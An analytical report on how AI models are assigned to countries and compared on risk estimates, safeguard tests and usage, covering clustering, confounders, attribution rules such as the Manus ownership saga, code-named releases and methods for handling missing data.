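Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked a far larger set of 241 models how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control over the future. The models came from 17 American developers, 13 Chinese developers and 3 based elsewhere. Their median answer was 10 percent.

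Chinese developers' models gave somewhat higher risk estimates than American ones, with an odds ratio of 1.25 (95 percent confidence interval 1.03 to 1.52, p = 0.023). If an American model put the risk at 10 percent, the Chinese equivalent would be about 12 percent. But Kauk's test for any difference among the three regional groups gave a p-value of 0.069, just above the usual limit of 0.05. The evidence for a regional difference is therefore borderline, and the difference would be small. A higher estimate also doesn't make a model safer, since a model can describe the danger of AI at length and still help a user build malware.

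Kauk's regression adjusts for release date, price, open weights and other factors. It also gives each developer its own baseline, so that models from the same company aren't treated as independent pieces of evidence.

### Why sixty models can count as eleven

Models from the same developer tend to behave alike because they often share training data, safety methods and staff. Statisticians call this clustering. They measure its effect with the design effect, the factor by which clustering reduces the useful size of a sample:

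Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of models per developer, and ρ is the correlation between models from the same developer. If ρ is 0, a developer's models are no more alike than models from different developers. If ρ is 1, they all give the same result, so testing a second one adds no information.

Suppose a researcher tests 60 models, ten from each of six developers, and results for models from the same developer have a correlation of 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 60 models provide about as much information as 60 / 5.5 ≈ 11 independent ones.

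Now suppose that three of the developers are Chinese and three American, and that the models' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. Treating all 60 models as independent gives a margin of error of about 10 points for the difference between the countries. Allowing for clustering raises it to about 24 points, so a 15-point gap that looked convincing could easily be due to chance. Even 24 points understates the uncertainty, because three developers per country are too few to show how much developers vary.

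Testing more models from the same six companies would barely help. A sample of 600 models, 100 from each company, would still give only about as much information as 12 independent models. Sixty models from 30 developers, two from each, would give as much as 40. Developers aren't always independent either, since one may build its model on another's.

ELBench has nine models but only seven developers, if the team behind the two InnoSpark models counts as one. On refusal, all three American developers ranked below all four Chinese ones. If country had no effect, a complete split would occur in 2 of 35 equally likely arrangements, one with the American developers at the bottom and one with them at the top, so the probability is about 6 percent. This is the clearest split seven developers can produce, but it narrowly misses the usual 5 percent standard for statistical significance. A much larger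 sample may not exist, because so few companies train frontier models.

### Safeguards, open weights, release dates and language

Even when a comparison includes enough developers, a difference between two countries' models may come from a confounder rather than from where the developers are. A confounder is a factor that differs between the groups and independently affects the result.

A company that runs its own model can add system-level safeguards, such as a filter that checks requests and answers, to the refusals the model learned in training. CAISI tested the American models' security and safeguards with these filters on, as the public would encounter them. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and the other Chinese open-weight models and ran them on its own servers without extra filters. CAISI acknowledges that tests through the Chinese companies' own services might give different results, especially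 on security and safeguards.

Suppose two models each refuse 60 of 100 dangerous requests, and one of them has a filter that stops half of the remaining 40. Testers would record 80 refusals for the model with the filter and 60 for the model without it, although both developers trained their models equally well.

Whether the filters should be on depends on the question. A security official who wants to know what criminals can obtain should test the downloaded version without filters, because criminals can download it too. Criminals can also alter the weights to remove the model's learned refusals, so CAISI treats its results for open-weight models as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse them. But a researcher who wants to know which country's developers train more cautious models should switch off the American models' filters as well. CAISI could perhaps have made this comparison,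 because it had access to versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without filters, which it used to measure capability.

Differences in openness also complicate comparisons between countries. The Chinese models in CAISI's evaluations are open-weight, and most of the American ones are closed. If every Chinese model in a study were open and every American one closed, no statistical adjustment could separate the effect of country from the effect of openness. Researchers therefore need to include exceptions to this pattern, such as OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. CAISI included gpt-oss in its 2025 evaluation, but its published summary gives one jailbreak figure for all the American models. Comparing gpt-oss alone with DeepSeek would be more informative because both are open-weight.

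Of Kauk's 241 models, 119 were open-weight, enough to estimate the two effects separately. Openness made almost no difference to the level of risk that models stated. It could matter much more for jailbreaks, where a host's filters block some attempts.

Release dates matter because both capabilities and safeguards change within months. DeepSeek released R1-0528 in May 2025, three months before GPT-5 came out. An analyst can match models by date or by capability, but often not both. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. Matching by date suits a buyer choosing between current products, while matching by capability is better for judging how careful developers are at the same stage. CAISI's safeguard tests compared GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.5 and several versions of Opus, but not with GPT-5.2.

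The size of a gap can also depend a lot on which models are compared. The security firm Irregular found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated cyberattacks at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate, non-identical test. Anthropic reported a much smaller gap between GLM-5.3, which developed working attacks in 12 percent of attempts, and its own Mythos model, which did so in 14 percent.

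The language of a test can matter as much as the choice of model. CAISI asked Kimi K2 Thinking politically sensitive questions in four languages. The model's answers matched about 26 percent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when it was asked in Chinese, but only 7 percent in English, and it showed little censorship in Spanish or Arabic. Testing only in English would have made the model seem relatively uncensored.

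Refusals of dangerous requests may vary between languages in the same way, and American models may have their own weaknesses in Chinese. Testers can check by asking every model the same translated questions and reporting the results for each language separately. If a model's safeguards fail only in Chinese, an average across languages would understate how well they work for an English-speaking school and overstate how well they work for a Chinese-speaking one.

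## Rules for assigning a model to a country

Evaluators such as CAISI and the ELBench team treat each developer's country as known. This assumption is reliable for OpenAI and DeepSeek, which each have their head office, legal registration and most of their staff in one country. It is less reliable for Google DeepMind, a London laboratory with an American owner, or for Manus, an AI agent that analysts could have called Chinese, Singaporean or American within a single year. Anyone compiling national totals needs a rule for such cases, and at least five exist.

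### Five attribution rules

An analyst using author affiliation credits a model to every country where an author of the paper that introduced it has an institution. This is a common way to measure where scientific research is done, but it suits AI models less well because companies produce most of them. Stanford HAI classes 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 as industry's own work and only one as purely academic. A company may release a model without a paper, or with a long list of authors but no affiliations. The rule is also unclear about an engineer who works for Meta in Paris, since the company is American but the office is in France.

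Headquarters are easier to find, and executives usually decide there whether to release a model. But a start-up can move its headquarters within months, and a subsidiary's headquarters may be in a different country from its parent's.

A company's place of incorporation is the country or state where it is legally registered. Analysts can check it in official records, and it determines which company law binds the directors. But founders often choose it to reduce taxes or suit investors, so it may not show where anyone works. Staufer and colleagues use incorporation in the AI Agent Index, where 21 of the 30 agents come from American companies and five from Chinese ones. The other four are two German agents (from SAP and n8n), a Norwegian one (from Opera) and Manus, which is listed under the Cayman Islands.

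Analysts can also assign a model to the country of the developer's parent company, which appoints the managers and receives the profits. This rule is hard to apply to start-ups in which no shareholder has control. An acquisition can immediately change a model's country, even if the same people keep working on it in the same offices.

The place of training is where the computers were. It shows which countries have the data centres and electricity for large models, and which government could have interrupted the work. But developers rarely disclose it, and they can rent computers abroad. If Tern, the imaginary company in Toronto, had rented a Norwegian data centre for a month to train Heron, the model would be assigned to Norway even though nobody there had designed it. Epoch AI's public database has fields for the type, number and power draw of the chips used in training, but none for their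 location or for the developer's parent company or place of incorporation.

### What the AI Index and Epoch AI count

Stanford HAI's AI Index assigns models to countries by author affiliation. A model counts for every country where "at least one author" of the paper that introduced it works at an institution there, so a model with authors in three countries can count three times. On this basis, the United States produced 50 notable models in 2025, China 30 and South Korea 5. Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom had one each. Epoch AI's staff choose the notable models by hand, using criteria such as state-of-the-art results, historical significance and citations, so the totals don't cover everything developers released.

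Epoch AI also supplies the country data, but it assigns a model to a country by which organisations built it, whereas Stanford HAI goes by who wrote the paper. Epoch AI's field records the "country/countries associated with the developing organization(s)", and staff can mark an organisation with ties to several countries as "Multinational". Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* also uses Epoch AI's data, but gives two definitions of a model's country on the same page. One uses the authors' "primary organization", and under the other a model can count for every country where an author's institution is located.

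These definitions all give the same country for GPT-5, but not for StarCoder 2, a family of coding models released in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists Hugging Face, ServiceNow, NVIDIA and BigCode as StarCoder 2's developers and the United States as its only country. BigCode was an open research collaboration with contributors in many countries. Under Stanford HAI's rule, one author at a Canadian university would make StarCoder 2 a Canadian model as well.

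The way Epoch AI assigns Google's models to countries raises doubts about the published totals. It credits Google DeepMind's Gemini models to both the United Kingdom and the United States, but credits Gopher and Chinchilla, which DeepMind introduced in 2021 and 2022, to the United Kingdom alone. Google had owned DeepMind since 2014, so Epoch AI can't have been going by ownership. It probably added the United States because Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its American research group, in 2023.

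Stanford HAI counts 12 notable models from Google in 2025 but only one for the United Kingdom. If researchers at British institutions had helped write the papers for even six of Google's models, the United Kingdom should have ranked above South Korea. Stanford HAI attributes DeepMind's research to Google in its count by organisation. It may have done the same in its count by country, treating DeepMind's London researchers as members of an American institution. If so, the author rule would partly depend on where the parent company is based.

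Epoch AI's British total has also risen in a way that is hard to explain. *Large-Scale AI Models*, an earlier count of models trained with more than 10²³ operations, listed 14 for the EU and 6 for the United Kingdom. By September 2025, *Data on AI Models* listed 45 and 41. The British total would have grown faster if staff had started crediting Gemini models to both the United States and the United Kingdom, but Epoch AI's changelog, whose last entry is from July 2025, mentions no such change.

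Comparing different editions of the AI Index can be misleading too, because Epoch AI keeps adding older models to its database, so the totals for past years grow after publication. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* (2025) counted 40 notable models from the United States, 15 from China and 3 from Europe for 2024. The 2026 edition reports that releases fell in all major regions, but comparing the totals for 2025 with those earlier counts makes China's output appear to have doubled in a year.

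### Whole and fractional counting

When a model has more than one country, the analyst has to decide how much credit each gets. In whole counting, every country gets a full credit. In fractional counting, the countries share one credit. A country's totals are:

Whole count: W = n

Fractional count: F = 1/k₁ + 1/k₂ + … + 1/kₙ

Here n is the number of models credited to the country, alone or jointly, and each k is the number of countries that share one of those models.

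Under Epoch AI's country labels, whole counting of Gemini 3 Pro, StarCoder 2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 gives the United States 2 credits, the United Kingdom 1 and China 1, for a total of four credits from three models. Fractional counting gives the United States 1.5, the United Kingdom 0.5 and China 1, for a total of three.

Fractional counting is better for dividing a world total. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* uses it to divide the computing power used to train Epoch AI's notable models between the United States, China and everywhere else. Whole counting would have counted the computing power behind each Gemini model twice. But equal shares are crude, because a country with one author out of 50 gets as much credit as the country with the other 49. An analyst with a complete list of authors could instead give the countries 1/50 and 49/50, although this still gives an intern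 as much credit as the lead engineer.

The choice could change the ranking for 2025. The American total of 50 notable models very likely includes Google's 12, since the other American organisations in Stanford HAI's chart have only about 40. If all 12 came from Google DeepMind, and the United Kingdom's single model came from another developer, whole counting would give the United States 50 models and the United Kingdom 13. Fractional counting would give them 44 and 7. Assigning the 12 models to the United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, would give them 38 and 13.

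The United Kingdom would overtake South Korea in all three cases. The American lead over China would shrink from 20 models to 14 with fractional counting, and to 8 if Google's models counted only as British.

### Four models under five rules

The table assigns four models or products to countries as of 31 December 2025, the cut-off date of the AI Agent Index. It uses whole counting.

| Rule | Gemini 3 Pro | StarCoder 2 | Manus | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Totals |
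|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author affiliation | UK and US | US and several others | China (team at launch) | China | US 2, China 2, UK 1, plus StarCoder 2's other countries |
| Headquarters | UK | US | Singapore | China | US 1, UK 1, Singapore 1, China 1 |
| Incorporation | US (Google) | US | Cayman Islands | China | US 2, Cayman Islands 1, China 1 |
| Parent company | US | US | US (Meta) | China | US 3, China 1 |
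| Place of training | Not recorded | Not recorded | Not recorded | Not recorded | None |

The American total varies from one to three. Only DeepSeek-V3.2 stays in the same country under every rule that gives an answer.

Some entries required further choices. Gemini 3 Pro is British under the headquarters rule because BBC News describes DeepMind as London-based, but using the headquarters of the whole Google group would make it American. For incorporation, the table uses Google, the American company that offers Gemini to customers, but using DeepMind's British company would make it British. For StarCoder 2, the parent-company row uses the three companies themselves. Manus is a product with no introductory paper to list authors, so the first row uses the location of its team.

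### How Manus changed countries

Butterfly Effect, the developer of Manus, was founded in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). It launched Manus in March 2025. The Business Times' *Manus eyes US$4 billion value in first round since Meta breakup* reports that the company moved staff to Singapore after the American venture capital firm Benchmark invested. That summer, it rebranded Manus as a Singapore company and laid off staff in China.

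Meta acquired Manus on 29 December 2025, two days before the AI Agent Index's cut-off date. The Associated Press's *Meta claims ‘no continuing Chinese ownership interests in Manus AI’* (2025) gave the reported price as more than $2 billion. Manus was no longer Chinese by headquarters, incorporation or parent company.

The Chinese authorities stopped the sale anyway. *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) reports that they opened an investigation soon after the announcement, although Meta maintained that the deal was legal. In April 2026, China's economic planning agency ordered the companies to cancel the deal. Beijing also reportedly restricted foreign travel by two of Manus's co-founders, according to an AFP report in Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars*.

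Manus and Meta separated their operations in May and stopped sharing data. The founders and some earlier investors then bought the company back for $2 billion. Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026) cites a person close to Manus who said the Chinese technology company Tencent had acquired Benchmark's former stake and become the largest shareholder. The Business Times adds that regulators blocked an attempt to bring in new investors during the buyback because they wanted to restore the original ownership. In October, Butterfly Effect raised more than $500 million in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital.

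An analyst using the parent-company rule would have counted Manus as American in January 2026 and probably as Chinese by late August. The second label is debatable because Tencent may not control Manus, despite being its largest shareholder. In October, AFP still described Manus as founded in China and based in Singapore, while The Business Times called it a contender for "China’s most valuable startup in its field". A database that stores only one undated country for each developer can't record these changes and disagreements.

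The country label also affects the safety comparison in the AI Agent Index. Manus and Moonshot AI tied for the least public safety information. The AI Agent Index lists Manus under the Cayman Islands, so Manus doesn't lower the average for China or the United States. Listing it under either country would make that country's developers look less open about safety.

### Grouping countries into regions

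Analysts often combine countries into regions, and this can affect the totals as much as the attribution rule does. Stanford HAI counts Hong Kong separately from China, and for 2025 it lists one notable model from Hong Kong and 30 from China. Combining them barely changes the total, but it can be hard to decide which of the two an organisation belongs to. Stanford HAI's list of organisations includes both the Hong Kong Polytechnic University and the CUHK Shenzhen Research Institute, which belongs to a Hong Kong university but is in mainland China.

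Whether to combine Hong Kong with mainland China depends on the purpose of the study. China's measures on generative AI apply only in the mainland, so a study of how they affect local developers should keep Hong Kong separate. But a study of which developers Beijing could put pressure on should include Hong Kong, because China's national security law applies there.

A total for "Europe" depends on whether it includes the United Kingdom. Stanford HAI's European total of two for 2025 matches its figures of one model each for France and the United Kingdom, so leaving out the United Kingdom would halve it. Epoch AI reports the EU and the United Kingdom separately. If Google's 12 models counted as British, Europe's total could rise to 14, and 13 of those would come from the United Kingdom, where the EU's AI Act isn't domestic law. Someone who wants to know how developers fare under that law should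 use the EU figures, even if the numbers are very small.

"Western" is the least useful of these categories. In Hung's study of fabricated answers, it combined the models with the highest and lowest error rates, Meta's and Mistral's. It is also unclear whether the category should include South Korea's LG AI Research, which had four notable models in 2025. The Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, which developed the Falcon models, is neither Western nor Chinese. Poleg's division into the United States, China and all other countries avoids these problems, although the countries in his third group have little in common.

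### Which rule suits which question

To assess legal control, an analyst should record both where a company is incorporated and where it has its headquarters. The country of incorporation sets the directors' basic duties, but the country where the company has its headquarters can more easily question managers and search for documents. If only one can be recorded, headquarters is usually better, because knowing about a registration in the Cayman Islands is of very little help in working out who could make Manus change its product. Neither shows every law that applies, since some laws also cover foreign companies that sell in a jurisdiction.

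Author affiliation is the best rule for measuring research capacity, provided the analyst uses where people work instead of their employer's nationality. DeepMind's researchers in London add to British capacity even though an American company owns the laboratory, because they train other researchers there and may leave to start companies nearby. Dividing credit among countries by their share of authors prevents one collaborator from earning a country full credit. If a model has no usable list of authors, the location of the developer's research staff is a reasonable substitute.

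No single rule assigns economic benefit to a country, because profits, wages and construction spending can go to different countries. Profits go to a company's owners. Benchmark left Manus with several times its original investment, so Americans made money from a company with Chinese founders and a head office in Singapore. Wages and income tax go mostly to the country where the staff are, so an official who wants to know whether AI creates jobs would learn little from the parent company's address. Spending on data centres depends on where developers train and run their models.

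Exposure to a government's demands is the hardest to measure. Rules based on headquarters, incorporation or parent company would not have identified China as the country whose government could undo Meta's purchase of Manus. Beijing's influence seems to have come from the company's Chinese origins, founders and technology, so a security analyst needs to record those as well. As a consequence of the reversal, Manus told some users that it would delete data they had created after the acquisition.

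Whole counting is the right method here. A developer that must answer to both the US and Chinese governments isn't half as exposed to each, so splitting the credit would understate both risks. One objection is that nearly every large developer would then count as exposed to several governments, making the category too broad to be useful. Recording what each government can do would help. China's power to cancel the sale of Manus is well documented, but this doesn't show that the Chinese government could obtain users' conversations or have a backdoor put into the product. A purchasing officer would need separate evidence for either.

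## When developer or release information is missing

People knew who had built Manus even while they disputed which country it belonged to. Many other models can't be assigned to a country under any rule because nobody has published the necessary facts. The developer may be anonymous or have no clear location, or a source may leave out the model's exact version or release date. Some models are missing from the databases.

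### Models released under code names

On 11 March 2026, a free model called Hunter Alpha appeared with no named developer on OpenRouter, a platform that gives software developers access to many companies' models. The Standard's *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4* describes speculation that DeepSeek was testing its next model. A week later, the Chinese phone and car maker Xiaomi said the model was its own, according to RTHK's *Xiaomi admits being behind mystery AI model 'ambush'* (2026). An analyst who relied on the speculation would have correctly added the model to China's total but credited it to the wrong company.

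*有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark, lists several similar cases. Pony Alpha, which appeared in February, was an early version of Z.ai's GLM-5. Elephant Alpha, from April, came from the Chinese company Ant. HappyHorse, a video model, reached first place in a public ranking before Alibaba claimed it. Hindustan Times' *Mystery AI model Ox Alpha draws developers with free access* suggests that companies release models anonymously to experiment more freely. OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA have also tested models anonymously on OpenRouter, so a code name is not evidence that a model is Chinese.

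Another model, Ox Alpha, appeared on 20 August 2026, and four days later no company had confirmed that it was the developer. Users suspected a link to Z.ai because of the model's error messages and the way it splits text into units. Constantin (2026) reports in *A free AI model is winning over developers* that the unnamed provider kept every prompt. Users who sent it their code therefore couldn't tell which company held the code or which government could demand it.

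Some users had run software benchmarks on Ox Alpha. A safety test that week would have produced a result that couldn't be assigned to a country. A database should list such a model's country as "unknown", with a date, until a company claims it. The database should then link the code name to the final name, or it may count Hunter Alpha and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro as two Chinese models. Test results for the two should stay separate, because Hunter Alpha was an early version and Xiaomi may have changed the safeguards before release.

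### Downloads that no country can claim

Many open-weight models come from people who publish under a username and never give a location. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, using its internal download records from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads, which left 851,000 models with 2.2 billion downloads in total.

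The team assigned countries by hand. They looked for each organisation's website through its Hugging Face page and recorded where it had its headquarters. They labelled organisations based mainly online as "Online", and those without a main headquarters in one country as "International". If no organisation seemed to be behind a model, they labelled it "Individual". To protect individual users' privacy, the team did not look up their countries.

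The table shows each group's share of downloads. It counts only downloads within a year of a model's creation, to exclude software that keeps downloading old models automatically.

| Origin | Whole period | Models created August 2024 to August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaffiliated users | 38.7% | 33.8% |
| International or online organisations | 11.3% | 23.8% |
| United States | 27.5% | 15.8% |
| China | 6.3% | 17.1% |
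| United Kingdom | 5.7% | 3.6% |
| Germany | 4.2% | 0.4% |
| France | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| India | 0.9% | 3.4% |

Models that cannot be attributed to any country account for 57.6 percent of recent downloads, compared with 50 percent over the whole period. One individual user, Bingsu, received 5.3 percent of downloads over the whole period, more than Facebook or OpenAI. A safety comparison limited to organisations with a known country would therefore miss most of what people have recently downloaded.

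China overtook the United States among the newer models by only 1.3 percentage points, and this lead could depend on how one account was classified. The account, lmstudio-community, repackages other developers' models in more efficient formats and received 16.4 percent of the recent downloads. Longpre and colleagues classed it as international or online. If they had found that its organisers were based in the United States, the American share would have been 32.2 percent, nearly twice China's.

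The labels also cover two situations that a database should code separately, "unknown" and "no single country". An individual user is in some country, even if the researchers chose not to find out which. An online community with members in ten countries may not belong to any one of them, and further research wouldn't change that.

### Missing versions and dates

Sources often name a model too vaguely to show which version they mean. For *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million scientific papers and found 157,446, published between January 2023 and June 2026, whose authors had used a language model in their research. An author might write only "GPT" or give an exact version such as gpt-4-0613.

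Dunivin therefore counted families of models, such as GPT, Qwen and Llama, instead of versions. OpenAI's Codex, an AI agent, drafted the list of models and classified each one by its developer's country and whether its weights were open. Dunivin checked the classifications and published the sources for them.

If a paper names a particular release, the code for that release applies. If it names only the family, it gets the family's default code, provided the family's releases are similar enough. Families with both open and closed releases are coded "mixed". A paper that names only a mixed family does not automatically count as using an open-weight model. Of the 63,172 papers that used a single family, 724, or about 1 percent, could not be classified as open or closed.

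An AI agent makes it practical to code hundreds of names, but a person who checks a plausible answer may miss an error they would have avoided by looking up the answer themselves. To measure how often this happens, a second person could code a random sample without seeing the agent's answers.

A missing version rarely affects the country label. Alibaba, for example, is the original developer of every Qwen model. The version matters much more for safety, because DeepSeek's newer models did better than older ones in some of Fangcun's tests, and a result labelled only "DeepSeek" can't be matched to a particular product.

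In the first half of 2026, 44.0 percent of the papers that used a single model family used an open-weight one, and Chinese families accounted for 60.5 percent of that use. After adjusting for date and field, Dunivin also estimated that 37.1 percent of papers with a Chinese institution used a Chinese open-weight family, compared with 9.2 percent of papers with no visible link to China.

This comparison needs a country for the first or last author, and the article records gave one for only 42.6 percent of papers. Dunivin raised the figure to 77.1 percent by looking up authors' profiles, but it was still only 39.5 percent for 2026 papers that used Qwen, the most popular Chinese model family. Country information was therefore scarcest for recent Qwen users, whose location matters most to the finding.

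Dates can be incomplete too. For 4,001 papers in this analysis, Dunivin had only the year of publication, which the database recorded as 1 January. Taking that date literally would have made the research look older than it was, so Dunivin spread these papers over the year. Hugging Face did not record models' creation dates before 2022. For code-named models, an analyst has to choose between the date the model became available and the date its developer acknowledged it. Hunter Alpha was available on 11 March, but Xiaomi didn't acknowledge the model as its own until a week later.

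### Models that no database records

The AI Index's regional totals come from Epoch AI's database, which includes only the models its staff have found. Besides the 1,618 American and 849 Chinese models released by the end of 2025, Stanford HAI lists 330 from the rest of East Asia and the Pacific, 74 from the Middle East and North Africa, 21 from South Asia, and 2 from Latin America and the Caribbean. It calls the figures for the less represented regions "conservative estimates" because developers there document and report their models less systematically. Smaller language models from sub-Saharan Africa, such as AfriBERTa and EthioLLM, are not included.

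Epoch AI has three conditions for including a model. There must be reliable documentation that it exists and is relevant to machine learning, it must learn from data, and somebody must have trained it. If a company uses its own model internally and publishes nothing about it, the model would fail the first condition.

Notable models must also meet at least one stricter criterion, such as more than 5,000 citations, more than a million monthly users or a training cost above $1 million. A model for a language with few speakers will rarely meet any of these. But the regional totals aren't limited to notable models, so these criteria can't directly explain the gap.

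The way Epoch AI searches for models probably explains more of it. Its staff look through highly cited conference papers, leading companies' releases, news coverage and benchmarks. They usually add the most prominent releases within days, but can take months to add others. Their coverage is best for language and vision models, so a region that specialises in speech would look weaker than it is. AfriBERTa and EthioLLM both have published papers and seem to meet the three conditions for inclusion, which suggests the staff hadn't found them.

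Epoch AI's coverage of China may also be incomplete. In an analysis of computing power based on January 2025 data, Epoch AI says its team finds it harder to discover models through Chinese-language documents and websites. It expects this to matter little for the largest models, which attract more attention.

Undercounting affects some conclusions much more than others. It is unlikely to change the ranking of the largest producers, since even if the true South Asian total were ten times the recorded one, it would be only about an eighth of the recorded American total. But the data can't support a claim that sub-Saharan Africa develops no models, or a comparison of how many of its developers publish safety reports.

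Hugging Face data have a different gap. Longpre and colleagues could include only models that were still public when they collected their data. If a user had deleted a model, perhaps because it was dangerous, the study doesn't count its past downloads.

### Ways to treat unknown countries

Suppose a database lists 100 models, of which 50 are American, 30 are Chinese and 20 have no known country. The analyst can treat the 20 in at least five ways:

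| Treatment | China's share | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude the unknown models | 37.5% (30 of 80) | Assumes that the unknown models resemble the known ones |
| Keep an "unknown" category | 30%, with 20% unknown | Readers may take 30% as China's full share |
| Impute, or estimate, the missing countries | 37.5%, if the 20 divide like the other 80 | Makes guesses look like data |
| Label the strength of the evidence | 30% on strong evidence, or 38% if weaker evidence points to China for eight more | The weaker evidence may be wrong |
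| Calculate bounds | 30% to 50% | The range may be too wide to use |

The simplest approach is to exclude records with missing information, but this distorts the result if those records differ from the rest in what the study measures. In Dunivin's data, papers that used open-weight models were more likely to lack an author's country. Among 2026 papers that used a single model family, 44.0 percent used an open-weight one. Removing papers with missing information lowered that share to 35.8 percent.

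Excluding a model makes more sense when a missing fact makes the analysis impossible. In its analysis of computing power over time, Epoch AI left out 128 of 2,361 models that couldn't be graphed because they had no date or no estimate of the computing power used to train them.

In the same analysis, Epoch AI classed every model without a developer headquartered in China as "Not developed in China", so a model from an unknown country would count as non-Chinese. In the example of 100 models, this rule would put China's share at 30 percent without showing that the country was missing for 20 of them.

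Imputation works better for some facts than for others. Epoch AI used benchmark scores to estimate the computing power used to train 11 important models, including GPT-4o. It kept the estimates out of its database because they were speculative, and found that they barely changed the result. Benchmark scores tend to rise with computing power, but they are weak evidence of a developer's country. Dividing the 20 unknown models in proportion to the known ones adds 7.5 models to China's count but leaves its share at 37.5 percent, the same as if the unknown models were excluded, so it adds no information.

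Searching for missing facts is better than estimating them, as long as the search finds them for the cases that matter. Dunivin tested whether filling the remaining gaps with an author's last known institution changed the results. The odds that a paper with a Chinese institution used an open-weight family went from 2.23 to 2.19 times those of papers with no observed link to China, which suggests that the choice between the two sources made little difference. But the extra search found no more countries for Qwen papers from 2026, so it couldn't show whether the missing countries had biased the result.

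### Calculating the bounds

Bounds show the lowest and highest results that the missing facts would allow. For China's share of the models, they are:

Lowest share = C / N = 30 / 100 = 30%

Highest share = (C + U) / N = (30 + 20) / 100 = 50%

Here C is the number of models known to be Chinese, U is the number with no known country, and N is the total. The same method gives an American share between 50 and 70 percent. The analyst can therefore say that China has no more models than the United States, whichever countries the 20 unidentified models belong to, but can't say that China's share is 37.5 percent.

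Rates need more care, because a newly identified Chinese model changes both the number of Chinese models with a safety report and the total number of Chinese models. Suppose 12 of the 30 Chinese models have safety reports, and so do 4 of the 20 unknown ones. China's reporting rate is lowest if the 16 unknown models without reports are Chinese and the 4 with reports are not. It is highest in the opposite case:

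Lowest rate = 12 / (30 + 16) = 12 / 46 ≈ 26%

Highest rate = (12 + 4) / (30 + 4) = 16 / 34 ≈ 47%

Excluding the unknown models would give 40 percent, with no sign that the true figure might be 14 points lower.

The uncertainty can reverse a comparison between countries. If 30 of the 50 American models have safety reports, the United States leads by 60 percent to 40 when the unknown models are excluded. But if the 4 unknown models with reports are Chinese and the 16 without are American, China leads by about 47 percent to 45. If the 4 are American and the 16 are Chinese, the United States leads by 63 percent to 26. The United States could therefore be anywhere from slightly behind to 37 points ahead.

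Analysts need evidence to narrow the range of possible shares, even if the extreme cases are unlikely. On Hugging Face, China's share of recent downloads could be anywhere from 17.1 to 74.7 percent, depending on how many of the downloads without a country are Chinese. Nobody believes that all the unaffiliated users are in China, as the upper limit assumes. In the example with 20 unknown models, evidence that 10 of them were not Chinese would lower the upper limit from 50 to 40 percent.

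Bounds also can't account for models that no database records, because nobody knows how many there are. To estimate the number, researchers could search one region thoroughly, with help from people who know its languages and conferences. If they found 40 models and a database listed only 10 of them, the database's total for that region would be far too low.

### Labels for the strength of the evidence

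Nwatu, Amare and colleagues (2026), in *AtlasNLP*, developed a practical system for a similar problem with datasets, the collections of text and other material used to train and test language software. They wanted to know which countries' people and content the datasets represent. From papers in the ACL Anthology, a large archive of language-technology research, they compiled 13,462 dataset records and gave each one of three labels:

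| Label | Evidence | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Direct evidence that the content, participants, sources or collection came from a country | 2,447 (18.2%) |
| Inferred | Indirect evidence, such as a language variety specific to one place | 1,059 (7.9%) |
| Unattributed | Not enough evidence for either label | 9,956 (74.0%) |

Nwatu and colleagues base their main results on the explicit labels and repeat key analyses with the inferred ones added. Under the explicit labels, 79.2 percent of the possible combinations of a country and a language task, such as translation, have no dataset. Adding the inferred labels lowers this to 75.0 percent. Coverage is very uneven either way, so the finding doesn't depend on the inferred labels, which are weaker evidence.

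The team's first attempt shows why the standard of evidence matters. Software assigned the countries, and people who checked 400 records judged the country wrong in 187. Common mistakes included relying on the authors' institution, the language or a passing mention of a country. The team then tightened the rules, which removed the explicit label from 177 of the 187. In a separate check, a hand-made collection supported 94.7 percent of the explicit country assignments.

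The stricter rules may undercount datasets from countries whose researchers mostly use English. About 71 percent of the unattributed records include English, compared with 50 percent of the explicit ones, because English text could come from so many places. Nwatu and colleagues therefore treat a zero as a gap in the documentation, not as proof that a country has no datasets.

The same labels would suit a database of models. The evidence would count as explicit if a company had publicly claimed the model and its headquarters were known. Similar error messages would support only an inferred label. Fluent Chinese alone shouldn't be enough for either label, since developers anywhere can train a model on Chinese text. Hunter Alpha would have moved from inferred to explicit when Xiaomi claimed it, while Ox Alpha would still have been inferred on 24 August.

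The label would apply only to the developer's country. Even when that country is stated, the developer may not have disclosed whose model it started from, so the database would need a separate label for the base model.

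## Models built on another country's model

Many companies that release a model under their own name started from one that somebody else had already trained, often in another country. The new model then has two or more countries in its history, and what came from each depends on the method its developer used.

### Five ways to reuse a model

| Method | What the developer does | What remains of the earlier model |
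|---|---|---|
| Further training | Continues training an existing model on new data | Weights close to the originals, and any behaviour the new training didn't change |
| Merging | Combines the weights of several models | A blend of the parents' weights and behaviour |
| Compression | Stores weights less precisely (quantisation) or removes some (pruning) | Nearly the same model, usually slightly less accurate |
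| Copied component | Builds part of another model into a new one | The weights of that part |
| Distillation | Trains a model on another model's answers | No weights, but possibly skills, style and refusals |

In further training, the developer starts from the old weights (W) and changes each of them by some amount (Δ):

W′ = W + Δ

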